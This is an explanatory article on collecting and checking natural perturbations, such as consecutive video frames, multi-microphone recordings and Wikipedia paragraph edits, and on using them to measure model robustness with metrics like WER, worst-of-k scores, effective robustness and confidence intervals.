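# Natural perturbations in speech recognition and language processing: collecting them, checking them and using them to measure robustness

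## What a natural perturbation is, and the video method that language and speech research set out to copy

A speech recogniser turns a recording into text, and a reading-comprehension system answers questions about a passage. Researchers usually judge such systems by their score on a fixed set of test recordings or passages. That score does not show whether a system would still be right if an editor had worded the passage slightly differently or the microphone had been at the other end of the table. A system is robust to a change in its input if its output stays correct after the change. A natural perturbation is a change to the input that arose in the world, not from a program, and that should not alter the correct output.

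Language and speech research set out to copy a procedure from computer vision. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) gathered neighbouring frames from ordinary videos and had people check that each pair showed the same thing. They then measured how much accuracy image classifiers (programs that name the object in a picture) lost from one frame to the next.

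### Kinds of change to an input

If a volunteer tidies the wording of a Wikipedia paragraph used in a reading test, and the test questions still have the same answers, the new wording is a natural perturbation of the old one. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) built test sets from such edits in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*. The counterpart in speech is a recording of the same sentence from a second microphone across the room. An original example and its natural variants form a matched set, and the original is called the anchor. Because the right answer is the same throughout the set, if a model is right on the anchor and wrong on a variant, the difference between the two inputs is the likely cause.

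A synthetic perturbation is a change that a program produces. The tool described in *perturber* (Tran, 2026) offers 68 for text, including typing errors, extra spaces and altered capitals. For speech, the simplest method is to add random noise to a recording at a chosen loudness, as *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) does (ASR stands for automatic speech recognition). *FFASR* (2026) goes further and computes how echo-free speech would sound in 14 furnished rooms.

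Tran uses "natural" for any harmless edit that a real user could have made, such as a typing slip. Those edits are still synthetic in origin. A program that misspells words has to follow its programmer's guess about which slips people make and how often, whereas slips that people actually made require no guess.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model fail, in a way that would not mislead a person. In text, the attacker may add a distracting sentence to the passage. In speech, the attacker may compute a faint signal and mix it into a recording so that the recogniser outputs words nobody spoke. The alteration counts as adversarial only if the model fails. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), a paper about altered text that people wrote themselves, makes the same distinction and counts a text perturbation as one whether or not it changes any model's output. By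 definition, the attacked model fails on every example in an adversarial collection, so researchers cannot use the collection to estimate how often that model fails in ordinary use. Natural perturbations gathered without looking at any model's output at least make such an estimate possible.

In a natural distribution shift, the test data are unmodified but come from a new source. A reading test might switch from Wikipedia to Reddit, or a speech test from planned to spontaneous speech. Recognisers consistently do worse on spontaneous speech, according to Wormald and Harrington (2026) in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*. The new examples have no counterparts in the old data, so a lower score may mean that the model is fragile or just that the new material is harder. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in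 Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) use "natural distribution shift" more broadly, for any test on unmodified images. They distinguish "consistency shifts", such as those between neighbouring video frames, from "dataset shifts", and only the latter fit the narrower definition used here.

### Word error rate, exact match and F1

To test a recogniser, researchers run it on recordings for which a person has already written down the words. The human version is the reference transcript. The usual score, word error rate (WER), starts from the smallest number of edits that would turn one transcript into the other. The edits are wrong words (substitutions, S), missing words (deletions, D) and extra words (insertions, I). Dividing their sum by the number of words in the reference, N, gives the score:

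WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the reference is "the train to Leeds leaves from platform nine at noon", which has ten words, and the recogniser returns "the train to leads leaves platform nine at about noon". One word is wrong ("leads"), one is missing ("from") and one is extra ("about"), so the WER is 3/10, or 30%. A lower WER is better. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) notes that the WER exceeds 100% whenever extra words outnumber correct ones. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini, transcribing English in a quiet setting, had 2.1% wrong words, 1.1% missing and 3.7% extra, for a WER of 6.9%.

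WER counts each wrong word as an error, even when several come from the same mistake. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026), a recogniser transcribed "summer's" as "some of us". A listener would call that one mishearing, but WER counts it as three errors (one substitution and two insertions). When WER rises by a few points under a perturbation, the recogniser may therefore have made fewer separate mistakes than the rise suggests.

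Reading comprehension has two scores of its own. The best-known test is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced in *SQuAD*. Crowdworkers wrote more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph. The model gets the paragraph and the question and must return the answer. The first score, exact match, is the percentage of questions for which the model's answer is identical to one that people gave, ignoring punctuation and articles.

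F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that occur in the correct answer) and recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the model returned). Rajpurkar and colleagues found that people disagreed over pairs such as "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer phrase is the recorded answer and the model returns the shorter one, exact match is zero. Precision is 1 because both of the model's words are in the recorded answer, and recall is 0.5 because the recorded answer has four words, not counting "the". F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 67 on a scale of 0 to 100. If a question has several recorded answers, the highest score counts, and the test result is the average over all questions.

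Models overtook the human F1 score of 91.22 on the first version of this test in September 2018, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). After that, gaining another point on the original paragraphs meant little. It was more interesting to find out whether models would score as well on reworded paragraphs, which the original test set could not measure.

### From video frames to matched sets

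Shankar and colleagues started from two large collections of labelled video, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BoundingBoxes (YouTube-BB). From each video they drew one frame at random as the anchor. The ten frames before it and the ten after it, all within about 0.3 seconds of the anchor, became candidate variants. These candidates still needed checking. Even frames this close together quite often don't show the same scene, because the camera swings or the object moves fast and blurs.

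Four expert reviewers checked the pairs, each made up of an anchor frame and one candidate frame. For each pair, the reviewer decided whether the label was right and whether the two frames looked alike, and could answer "unsure". Under the written criteria, two frames were dissimilar if there was significant motion, a significant change of background or blur, or a distinctive feature visible in only one of them, such as a dog's face. Reviewers saw one pair at a time because people who look at a whole sequence can miss large changes, an effect psychologists call change blindness.

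The group then jointly reviewed every pair that a reviewer had marked as dissimilar, wrongly labelled or unsure, and counted a frame as similar only if a strict majority agreed. The paper mentions no second review of unflagged pairs, so the joint session, as described, did more to recover good pairs than to catch bad ones that the first review had missed.

YouTube-BB needed an extra step because its frames, labelled at one frame per second, had only one label each, although a frame may well show more than one kind of object. The reviewers inspected every anchor and added any missing labels, updating 834 anchors, or 41% of those they kept. Without the added labels, a classifier that correctly named an unlabelled object would have been marked wrong.

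| | ImageNet-Vid | YouTube-BB | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors reviewed | 1,314 | 2,467 | 3,781 |
| Anchors kept | 1,109 (84%) | 2,030 (82%) | 3,139 (83%) |
| Pairs reviewed | 26,029 | 45,631 | 71,660 |
| Pairs kept | 21,070 (81%) | 36,827 (81%) | 57,897 (81%) |

The reviewers threw out about one pair in five, even though the frames in each pair were at most a third of a second apart.

Shankar and colleagues then scored 45 classifiers twice, once on the anchors alone and once with a worst-of-k score, which counts a matched set as correct only if the model classifies every variant in it correctly. The best model on the ImageNet-Vid frames, a standard image network called ResNet-152 that had been trained further on that collection's training videos, fell from 84.8% to 70.2%. Its counterpart for YouTube-BB fell from 92.9% to 84.7%. Across all the classifiers, the median drop was 16 points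 on ImageNet-Vid and 10 on YouTube-BB. Systems that also have to locate the object lost a median of 14 points in mean average precision, their usual measure.

These were the best results of 2019. In the final version of the paper, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2021) added CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the web. CLIP's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 89.2% on the ImageNet-Vid frames and from 95.2% to 88.5% on the YouTube-BB frames, so the gap on ImageNet-Vid more than halved. The underlying fault has lasted, and in *Instant Video Models*, Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025) were still trying to fix networks whose output flickers when they process a video frame by frame.

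To measure the effect of the expensive human review, the researchers also scored the two ResNet-152 networks on the frames as they were before review. The paper reports that review reduced the drop in accuracy from 16.2 to 14.4 points on ImageNet-Vid and from 10.0 to 8.9 on YouTube-BB. (The accuracies printed beside those figures give drops of 14.6 and 8.2 after review, which match the drops reported elsewhere in the paper.) With either set of figures, review reduced the drop by between one and two points, so frames that had really changed cannot explain most of it.

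The review changed the scores more than it changed the drop between them. Removing mislabelled and blurry pictures raised accuracy on the anchors by 4.5 points on one collection and 4.8 on the other, and accuracy on the worst frames rose by more than 6. Bad data had lowered both scores, and much of that effect cancelled out in the difference between them, so anyone looking only at the drop would have underestimated how bad the unreviewed data were.

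Video compression could also have caused the drop, since most formats store some frames only as differences from others. When Shankar and colleagues left out the frames that depend on earlier ones, the drop on ImageNet-Vid shrank from 14.6 to 10.2 points. But only 415 of the 1,109 anchors remained in that test, and each presumably had fewer neighbours on which a model could fail. They concluded that compression was not a significant cause, which seems fair for most of the drop but less certain for the rest.

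At about the same time, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, ran a similar study on YouTube-BB and found a much smaller loss in accuracy. They took five frames on either side of each anchor, at 15 frames per second, so the time span was about the same. Nobody reviewed the frames. They measured conditional accuracy, which is the share of correctly classified anchors for which the model is also right a given number of frames away. Shankar and colleagues put the loss for the best classifiers in that study at about 3%.

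Most of the contrast comes from the choice of score. Suppose a model is tested on ten videos, with twenty neighbouring frames from each, and fails on ten of the 200 frames. Its average over frames is 95% however the failures are distributed. Its worst-of-k score is 90% if all ten failures are in one video, but 0% if there is one in every video. The average suits a use where the model is given a single frame from a random moment, while the worst case matters more for a car that has to get every frame right. The lack of review in Gu and colleagues' study should have made the drop look larger, since the content of some frames must have really changed, so it is unclear how much of even the 3% was a failure of robustness.

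Gu and colleagues also measured how much natural and adversarial changes to images overlap. Adversarial attacks are typically limited to changing each pixel value by less than 16 on a scale that runs to 255. Between video frames a fifteenth of a second apart, which can look the same to a viewer, the largest change in a pixel value averaged 213. Of the frame pairs where a model got the first frame right and the second wrong, fewer than 0.01% fell within the attackers' limit.

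### What changes when the input is text or speech

Shankar and colleagues ended by calling for "domain-specific strategies to collect, verify, and measure robustness" to natural perturbations in fields such as language processing and speech recognition. According to Wu and colleagues, Belinkov and Bisk had already done some work of this kind in 2018, when they tested translation systems on misspellings that other researchers had collected from Wikipedia edits. But in 2025 Wu and colleagues still described the study of natural perturbations as quite under-explored. Collecting natural perturbations, verifying them and measuring robustness to them are all harder outside video.

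Natural variants are harder to collect for text than for video, where neighboring frames already provide them. A researcher needs a passage that someone has rewritten for their own reasons, with both versions still available.

No speaker produces the same signal twice. In *Variability in Vowel Production within and between Days*, Heald and Nusbaum (2015) asked eight students to say seven isolated vowels ten times each, in the morning, afternoon and evening of three days. The students were very consistent, as one would expect in so simple a task, but their average pitch still rose by about 9 Hz over the day. Whole sentences vary in far more ways. *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition* lists speaking rate, stress, shouting and colds among the causes of variation within one speaker. A second reading of a sentence therefore differs from the first in many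 respects at once, and if the speaker drops a word, the reference transcript changes too. The surest way to hold the utterance fixed is to record it with several microphones at once, which somebody has to arrange beforehand.

Verifying is harder mainly in text. A picture can change slightly all over without anyone noticing. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (2023) explains that, because words are discrete, even a small change to a text is usually perceptible, and one substitution can alter the meaning of the sentence. If an editor corrects "the king died before the war" to "the king died after the war", the versions look almost identical but give opposite answers about whether the king lived to see the war. The video reviewers could check whether two frames looked alike, but that check is nearly useless for text, so reviewers have to read the text to decide whether the answer still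 holds.

Studies of synthetic edits suggest that the risk depends on the type of edit. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021), participants judged that 94% of samples with altered characters or certain mild word changes kept their meaning. The researchers did not expect meaning to survive as well with deleted words, synonyms, negation and changed word order, and had people check separately whether those samples still fitted their labels. Tran used a language model as the judge and got a same-meaning rate of 100% for layout changes and 74% for word changes.

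Robustness would be hard to measure even with perfect data. A small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a model is good. When Shankar and colleagues trained a network directly on the worst frame of each set, its drop shrank to 6.4 points, but it then recognised only 36.2% of the anchors. Speech is also harder to score than images, because an image label is either right or wrong, while a transcript usually has most of its words right. Few long recordings are transcribed without any error, so a rule requiring a perfect result on every variant would fail nearly every recogniser on nearly every matched set.

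## How a change in score becomes a measure of robustness

Suppose a model is right on 90% of the anchors in a collection of matched sets and on 84% of their variants. The errors behind this six-point drop might be concentrated in a few sets or scattered across many. Other models that start from 90% might lose two points, or twenty. People might find the variants harder too, and with only a few hundred sets, some of the drop may be due to chance. No single number covers all of this, so researchers use several measures, and the same model can look robust on one and fragile on another.

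### The average drop

The simplest measure is the absolute drop, which is the score on the anchors minus the average score on the variants. Dividing it by the score on the anchors gives the relative drop. If a model scores 90% on the anchors and averages 84% on the variants, the absolute drop is 6 points and the relative drop is 6/90, or 6.7%. The error rate, however, rises from 10% to 16%, a relative increase of 60%. Anyone who quotes a relative change therefore has to state whether it is relative to the score or to the error rate.

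Absolute and relative changes can also rank models differently. If one recogniser's WER rises from 2% to 4% and another's from 10% to 13%, the first has the smaller absolute increase (2 points against 3) but the larger relative one (100% against 30%). The absolute figure is more useful to someone correcting the transcripts, because each point is one more error per hundred words. The relative figure shows how much a perturbation multiplies a model's usual errors, and it tends to make very accurate models look bad.

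Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, used the absolute version to test recognisers and called it WER degradation:

WERD = WER(Xₛ) − WER(X)

Here X is a set of clean recordings and Xₛ is a set from some difficult condition s. For added noise, echo and special effects, Xₛ is an altered copy of X, so the speakers and words stay the same. Recordings of real accents, meetings and dinner parties had no clean copy, so for English, Shah and colleagues subtracted the WER on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook readings, from the WER on these recordings. But people talk differently at a dinner party than when narrating an audiobook, so part of this difference in WER comes from speech that is harder to recognize.

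Before averaging over conditions, Shah and colleagues divided each degradation by an estimate of how badly the condition damages the sound, so that mistakes on nearly clean audio count for more. On clean English, Nvidia's Canary had a lower WER than the large version of OpenAI's Whisper (6.0% against 8.0%), but its adjusted degradation was higher (17.5 against 13.0). One bad condition can dominate such an average. In Spanish, Canary ranked last of six models with 120.3, almost entirely because of its 699.9 on accented speech. Over the other six kinds of test, it averaged 23.7, second only to Whisper.

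### The worst variant in each set

An average also hides how the failures are spread over the sets, which the worst-of-k score brings out. Shankar and colleagues called their version pm-k, for "plus or minus k frames":

acc(pm-k) = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ max L(f(b), yᵢ), with the maximum over all frames b in Sₖ(aᵢ)

The i-th of the N anchors is aᵢ, its correct label is yᵢ, and Sₖ(aᵢ) contains the frames that reviewers accepted as similar to it. L is 0 if the model's answer f(b) for frame b is right and 1 if it is wrong, so one wrong answer in the set makes the maximum 1. Shankar and colleagues used k = 10, so a full set had about twenty variants.

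They also pointed out that if Sₖ(aᵢ) contained every image within a small distance of the anchor, the formula would be the standard definition of robustness to adversarial attack. In both cases the formula uses the inputs the model handles worst, so two models' scores can be based on different variants.

As in the earlier example of the ten videos, the result depends on whether failures cluster. Take a model that is right on 90% of inputs, and a test with four variants of each question. If failures fall independently, the model gets all four right with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If it always fails on the same tenth of the questions, whatever the wording, the score stays at 90%. And if no two failures ever share a question, 40% of the questions contain a failure and the score is 60%. The three cases move further apart as the sets grow:

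| Variants per set | Failures on the same sets | Failures independent | Failures spread as widely as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 80% |
| 4 | 90% | 66% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 0% |
| 20 | 90% | 12% | 0% |

Worst-of-k scores with different k are therefore not comparable. A model that gets 66% on sets of four may be no worse than one that gets 81% on sets of two. The same problem arises within a collection if reviewers rejected more variants for some anchors than for others, because a model is more likely to get every variant right in a smaller set. A researcher can correct for this by calculating, for each set, the chance that the model got all of m randomly drawn variants right. If the model got c of the set's n variants right, that chance is C(c, m) / C(n, m), where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. For example, a set where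 the model got 18 of 20 variants right would score 63% for draws of four.

For speech, where few long transcripts are perfect, a gentler version takes the recording with the most errors in each set and computes the WER from those recordings alone:

worst-of-k WER = Σᵢ maxᵣ e(i, r) / Σᵢ m(i)

Here e(i, r) is the number of errors in recording r of sentence i, and m(i) is the number of words in the sentence. If four microphones record a ten-word sentence and the recogniser makes 0, 1, 1 and 3 errors, the average WER is 12.5% and the worst-of-4 WER is 30%. This worst-case figure, too, tends to rise with each extra microphone, even if all are equally good, because each one adds another chance of a random error. It is better to measure the worst microphone by computing each microphone's WER over all the sentences and taking the highest.

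### Repeated answers and *Humanity's First Exam*

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature, so a model may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. This randomness alone lowers a worst-of-k score. A model that is right 95% of the time on every question gets a worst-of-4 score of about 81% on four identical copies of each question. A fair test would compare one answer to each of four variants with four answers to the anchor.

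Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness, but it also changes the model under test. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Evan Miller (2024) gives an example with true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right ranges evenly from one third to one. The model answers two thirds of them correctly on average, but three quarters at temperature zero, because it then always gives the more likely answer. Miller advises leaving the temperature unchanged and asking each question several times.

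*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency over repeats and variants together. The test has 136 families of four closely related questions, all meant to be easy for people, and each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers to a question are right, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all right is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4). Multiplying these chances for the four questions in a family gives the probability that sixteen answers, four to each question, are all right. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 85.8% on this stricter score. Small differences between models also grew on the stricter score, where Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 29.4 points, compared with 6.6 points on single tries.

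Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was right on 95.6% of single tries. If its failures were independent across all sixteen answers in a family, it would get all sixteen right in 0.956¹⁶ of the families, or 49%. Kelly and colleagues calculated that this would rise to 77.4% if the four questions were independent of each other but repeated answers to the same question clustered as they actually did. The model actually got all sixteen right in 80.5% of families. So it tends to get a particular question right every time or wrong every time, while failure on one question is only a weak sign that it will fail on the other three.

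Some of this apparent sensitivity to wording may arise because some variants are harder than others. In families where at least three models failed, the question that the most models failed accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on questions at random. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

These variants are also not natural perturbations. Kelly and colleagues wrote them for the test, allowed edits that change the correct answer, and kept only variants on which at least one model in a trial panel had failed. People attempted only one question from each family. The results are good evidence that small failure rates compound quickly, but they cannot show how often a model would fail on rewordings found in ordinary use.

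### Effective robustness

A drop in score is hard to interpret without knowing how much other models' scores drop. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted test, but its score also drops much more, by 14 points against 5. Effective robustness compares a model's score on the shifted test with the score that is normal for models with the same standard accuracy.

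To find out what is normal, researchers test many ordinary models on both sets and plot one score against the other. The points often lie close to a line, especially after a logit transformation, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line gives a predicted shifted score β(x) for any standard score x, and effective robustness ρ is the model's height above the prediction:

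logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b

ρ = shifted score − β(standard score)

The numbers w and b come from the fit. Suppose that w is 1 and b is −0.5. The first model's predicted score is then 70.8%, so its effective robustness is +4.2 points. The second model's prediction is 84.5%, and its effective robustness is −8.5 points. (The logit has no value for a WER of 100% or more, so for recognisers a plain logarithm is safer.)

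A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. On the ImageNet-Vid video frames, classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But when Taori and colleagues compared ResNet-50 models with and without this training, those with it scored an average of 8.5 points lower on the worst frames. They call this difference relative robustness, meaning the score on shifted data with an intervention minus the score without it. They argue that a useful intervention should improve both effective and relative robustness.

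The bigger problem is deciding which test to use as the reference. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) used the same shifted test to compare image models trained on ImageNet, the usual collection of labelled photographs, with models trained on YFCC, a collection of images with accompanying text. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models did when the reference was a YFCC test. A model tends to do poorly on a reference test that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts a low score on the shifted test, which the model easily beats.

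Shi and colleagues' remedy is to use a reference test for each source of training data and to fit a plane instead of a line:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

Shi and colleagues then compared ImageNet models with models trained on LAION, another collection of images with text. With ImageNet as the only reference, the LAION models had an average effective robustness of 6.0 points and the ImageNet models −5.1. With both references, both averages rounded to 0.0. On one of the four shifted tests, however, some LAION models that they had downloaded and not used for the fit still had an effective robustness of 7.5 points, down from 39.8.

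This method works only if researchers know what each model trained on, so it can't be applied to models whose developers keep their training data private. Speech research has the same difficulty. Whisper made far fewer errors on other recordings than expected from its LibriSpeech score, but the models it was compared with had trained on LibriSpeech and Whisper had not. Its low error rates are useful whatever their cause, but some of its height above the line may come from the choice of reference.

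### Overused tests, harder tests and the human baseline

When the shifted test consists of new examples, the gap between the two scores can have causes other than the shift. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, split it into three parts. Let L be a model's average loss, such as its error rate. S is the old test set and D is the source it came from, and S′ and D′ are the new test set and its source. Then:

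L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap. Developers try many models on a public test and keep what works, so their scores on it can be better than on fresh questions from the same source. The second is the distribution gap, the effect of changing the source. The third is the generalisation gap, which depends on which examples happened to be in the new test.

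Only the distribution gap concerns robustness. To isolate it, Miller and colleagues made a new test from Wikipedia, the source of the original test, and others from different sources. Scores on the new Wikipedia test differed from scores on the original by an average of 1.5 F1 points, and sampling error was about ±0.6 points. Neither amount could explain much of the 17.4 points that models lost on average on Amazon reviews.

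Matched sets hold the subject matter fixed, but they don't remove the adaptivity gap. If the anchors come from a well-known public test, a model may have been trained on them and their answers but not on the variants. Part of the drop in score would then come from the model having memorized the anchors.

Even a pure distribution gap doesn't prove that a model is fragile, because the new questions might be more ambiguous for people too. To test this, Miller and colleagues answered about a thousand questions from each test themselves, after practising on 500 others and checking their answers. Their score fell by 3.0 points on the Amazon reviews. The models' scores fell much further, so ambiguity can't explain most of the models' drop.

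A human baseline does not show that the new test is as hard as the old one in every respect. Kelly and colleagues found that people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well on counting objects, where models were weak. Across 19 kinds of task, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. If people score as well on a shifted test as on the original, the questions can still be answered, but they may more often require skills that models lack.

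### Error bars for matched sets

To see how much of a drop might be luck, suppose that the scores of 90% and 84% come from the same 200 matched sets, with one variant each, and that the model went from right to wrong on 16 sets and from wrong to right on 4. The 95% confidence interval for the drop, computed from the differences within each set, runs from 1.7 to 10.3 points. If a researcher instead treats the two scores as results from unrelated tests, the interval runs from −0.6 to 12.6 points, which includes zero.

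Evan Miller recommends this paired analysis for comparing two models on the same questions. The standard error (SE) of the difference is given by:

SE² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores, and r is the correlation between the scores across questions. The correlation is usually positive, since a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for another. Scores on an anchor and its variant should be at least as strongly correlated.

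The usual formulas also assume that the sets are independent, which is often false. Several questions may share a paragraph, and hundreds of recordings may share a speaker. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller got a standard error of 0.44 by treating the questions as independent and 1.34 after allowing for the shared passages. Several wordings of one question are not independent either, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

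In *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, Liu and Peng (2019) resample blocks of related speech recordings, such as everything one speaker said in a meeting. A program draws blocks at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test contained. It then computes the difference in WER between two systems on those blocks. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms the confidence interval.

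Liu and Peng found that one system's WER was 1.80 points lower than another's on recordings of meetings. Resampling single utterances gave an interval for this difference of 1.67 to 1.94 points, and resampling blocks of utterances gave 1.51 to 2.09, about twice as wide. In a simulation with blocks of 30 utterances and a correlation of 0.2, the 95% intervals from resampling single utterances contained the true difference only 54% of the time, while those from resampling blocks contained it 95% of the time. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) offers a way to estimate the blocks when it is unclear which recordings belong together.

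In a matched speech test, all of one speaker's anchors and variants should enter or leave the sample together, as one block. For edited text, the natural block is the article. A large collection can therefore have a rather small effective size. If ten speakers read a thousand sentences each, there are only ten blocks, and Liu and Peng's proof that their method works requires the number of blocks to grow without limit.

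Small tests need a different kind of interval. If a model gets all 20 sets right, every resample is also perfect, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), whose title refers to the central limit theorem behind the usual formula, compared several methods on simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions. On the small tests, only Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true score about as often as they should. For a perfect score on n sets, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is n / (n + 3.84), so 20 out of 20 gives a range of 84% to 100%.

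Shankar and colleagues used Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are slightly more conservative. Even with 1,109 sets, their best model's worst-of-k score of 70.2% on the ImageNet-Vid frames had an interval of 67.4% to 72.8%. Both kinds of interval treat the sets as independent, so if all 20 sets came from the same two articles, the interval of 84% to 100% would be too narrow.

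## Edited paragraphs: Wikipedia's revision history as a source of matched text

Wikipedia keeps the saved versions of its articles, so a researcher can usually see a paragraph before and after an edit. These pairs are the closest equivalent in text to neighbouring video frames. Volunteers made the edits without any model in mind, and anyone can download both versions.

Wikipedia revisions are only partly like video frames. Two frames a tenth of a second apart differ because time has passed, whereas an editor changes a paragraph because something in it, sometimes a fact, seemed to need changing. The next version may add a comma or replace half the text, and it may follow within a minute or after five years. The fact that two versions are consecutive therefore guarantees very little about how similar they are, so a collector has to test whether the old questions still have the same answers.

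### From an edit to a test question

Wu and colleagues automated this collection for reading tests in February 2025. To see how their program works, take an invented paragraph from a reading test:

> The Tarn Bridge opened in 1932 and carried two lanes of traffic. Its designer was Edith Marsh, who had earlier built the town's railway station.

The program downloads every revision of the article, strips out the formatting and splits the text into paragraphs. It then compares each revision with the one just before it and sorts the differences into additions, deletions and modifications. It keeps only the modifications, which have both a "before" and an "after". Suppose it finds that an editor changed the paragraph to this:

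> Edith Marsh, who had earlier built the town's railway station, designed the Tarn Bridge. It opened in 1932 with two traffic lanes.

Both versions must be longer than 500 characters, a minimum taken from SQuAD, so this pair would be too short. Next, the program looks for each test passage among the "before" versions and uses the matching "after" version as the variant. If a passage matches several edits, the program picks one at random. A paragraph can normally be the "before" version of two edits only if somebody undid the first, so vandalism and rejected changes are probably overrepresented among the variants of these passages.

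Finally, the program checks the questions. It keeps a question only if all the recorded answers still occur in the new version:

| Question | Recorded answer | In the new version? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designed the Tarn Bridge? | Edith Marsh | Yes | Kept |
| When did the bridge open? | 1932 | Yes | Kept |
| How much traffic did it carry? | two lanes of traffic | No | Dropped |

The result is two test sets with the same questions, one with the old paragraphs and one with the new. Each passage has only one variant, so Wu and colleagues report the relative change in score rather than a worst-of-k score.

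This check on the answers can wrongly drop or keep a question. It drops the third question, which any reader could still answer. If the editor had written that Paul Roth designed the bridge after Edith Marsh turned the job down, the check would keep the first question even though its answer would now be wrong.

### How much the models lose

Wu and colleagues first tested 16 encoder-only models, BERT and its relatives. These fairly small models are trained on SQuAD's own questions and answer by marking a stretch of the passage rather than writing text. On the first version of SQuAD, the edits lowered the models' F1 by between 0.2% and 1.0% of its original value.

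SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that the passage does not answer, which a model has to recognise. On this dataset, the models lost 0.4% to 1.5% overall. They lost 1.4% to 3.1% on answerable questions, but 10 of the 16 improved on unanswerable ones. This pattern would be expected if unfamiliar wording made models more likely to decide that a question has no answer.

Larger models did about as well. Wu and colleagues ran Google's Flan-T5 and several chat models on the same full sets and reported 20 changes in score. All but one were between a loss of 1.4% and a gain of 0.4%. The exception was Falcon-7B, which lost 5.4% on SQuAD 2.0. (Chat models tend to answer in whole sentences, so their score is inclusion match, which counts a response as right if it contains a correct answer.)

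Much bigger losses appear on two "challenge sets", which Wu and colleagues built from the encoder models' failures. They kept a question only if at least one of those models was right on one version of the paragraph and wrong on the other. For each pair, they then treated as the "original" whichever version made the failures more numerous, so edits that mostly helped the models were either reversed or left out. On the 234 questions from the first version of SQuAD, OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 93.2% to 85.9%, a net loss of 17 questions. Ten models took both the full test and this challenge set. The table leaves out the smaller versions of Flan-T5 and Falcon:

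| Model | Change on all edited passages | Change on the challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL | −1.0% | −11.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.9% | −8.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.4% | −15.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −1.0% | −12.1% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.4% | −13.2% |
| Falcon 40B | −0.8% | −9.8% |

The choice of questions makes the ten models' losses look larger, even though none of those models was used to make it. Suppose that edits help models exactly as often as they hurt them. A first model answers 95% of a thousand questions correctly on the old paragraphs and 95% on the new ones, but its 50 errors fall on different questions each time. If a researcher keeps only the 50 questions that this model got right before the edit and wrong after it, its score on them drops from 100% to zero. A second model is equally accurate and shares a fifth of the first model's errors on each version. Its score on those 50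 questions falls from about 96% to 80%, although its score on the full thousand does not change.

The challenge sets show that the errors of small, older models carry over to GPT-4o. The left-hand column is a better measure of how often an edit causes an error, which the challenge sets can't show.

It would be wrong to conclude that edits hardly matter, however. Wu and colleagues also ran their program on seven other reading tests, this time without selecting for failures, and 13 chat models lost a good deal more:

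| Test | Kind of question | Average change | Range over 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes or no | −3.9% | −6.6% to +1.2% |
| HotpotQA | Needs facts from several paragraphs | −4.7% | −5.9% to −2.6% |
| TyDi QA (English) | Written by people who wanted to know the answer | −8.6% | −14.5% to −1.7% |
| AdversarialQA, BiDAF part | Written to defeat the model BiDAF | −11.0% | −14.5% to −5.8% |
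| AdversarialQA, RoBERTa part | Written to defeat RoBERTa | −11.1% | −14.3% to −8.5% |
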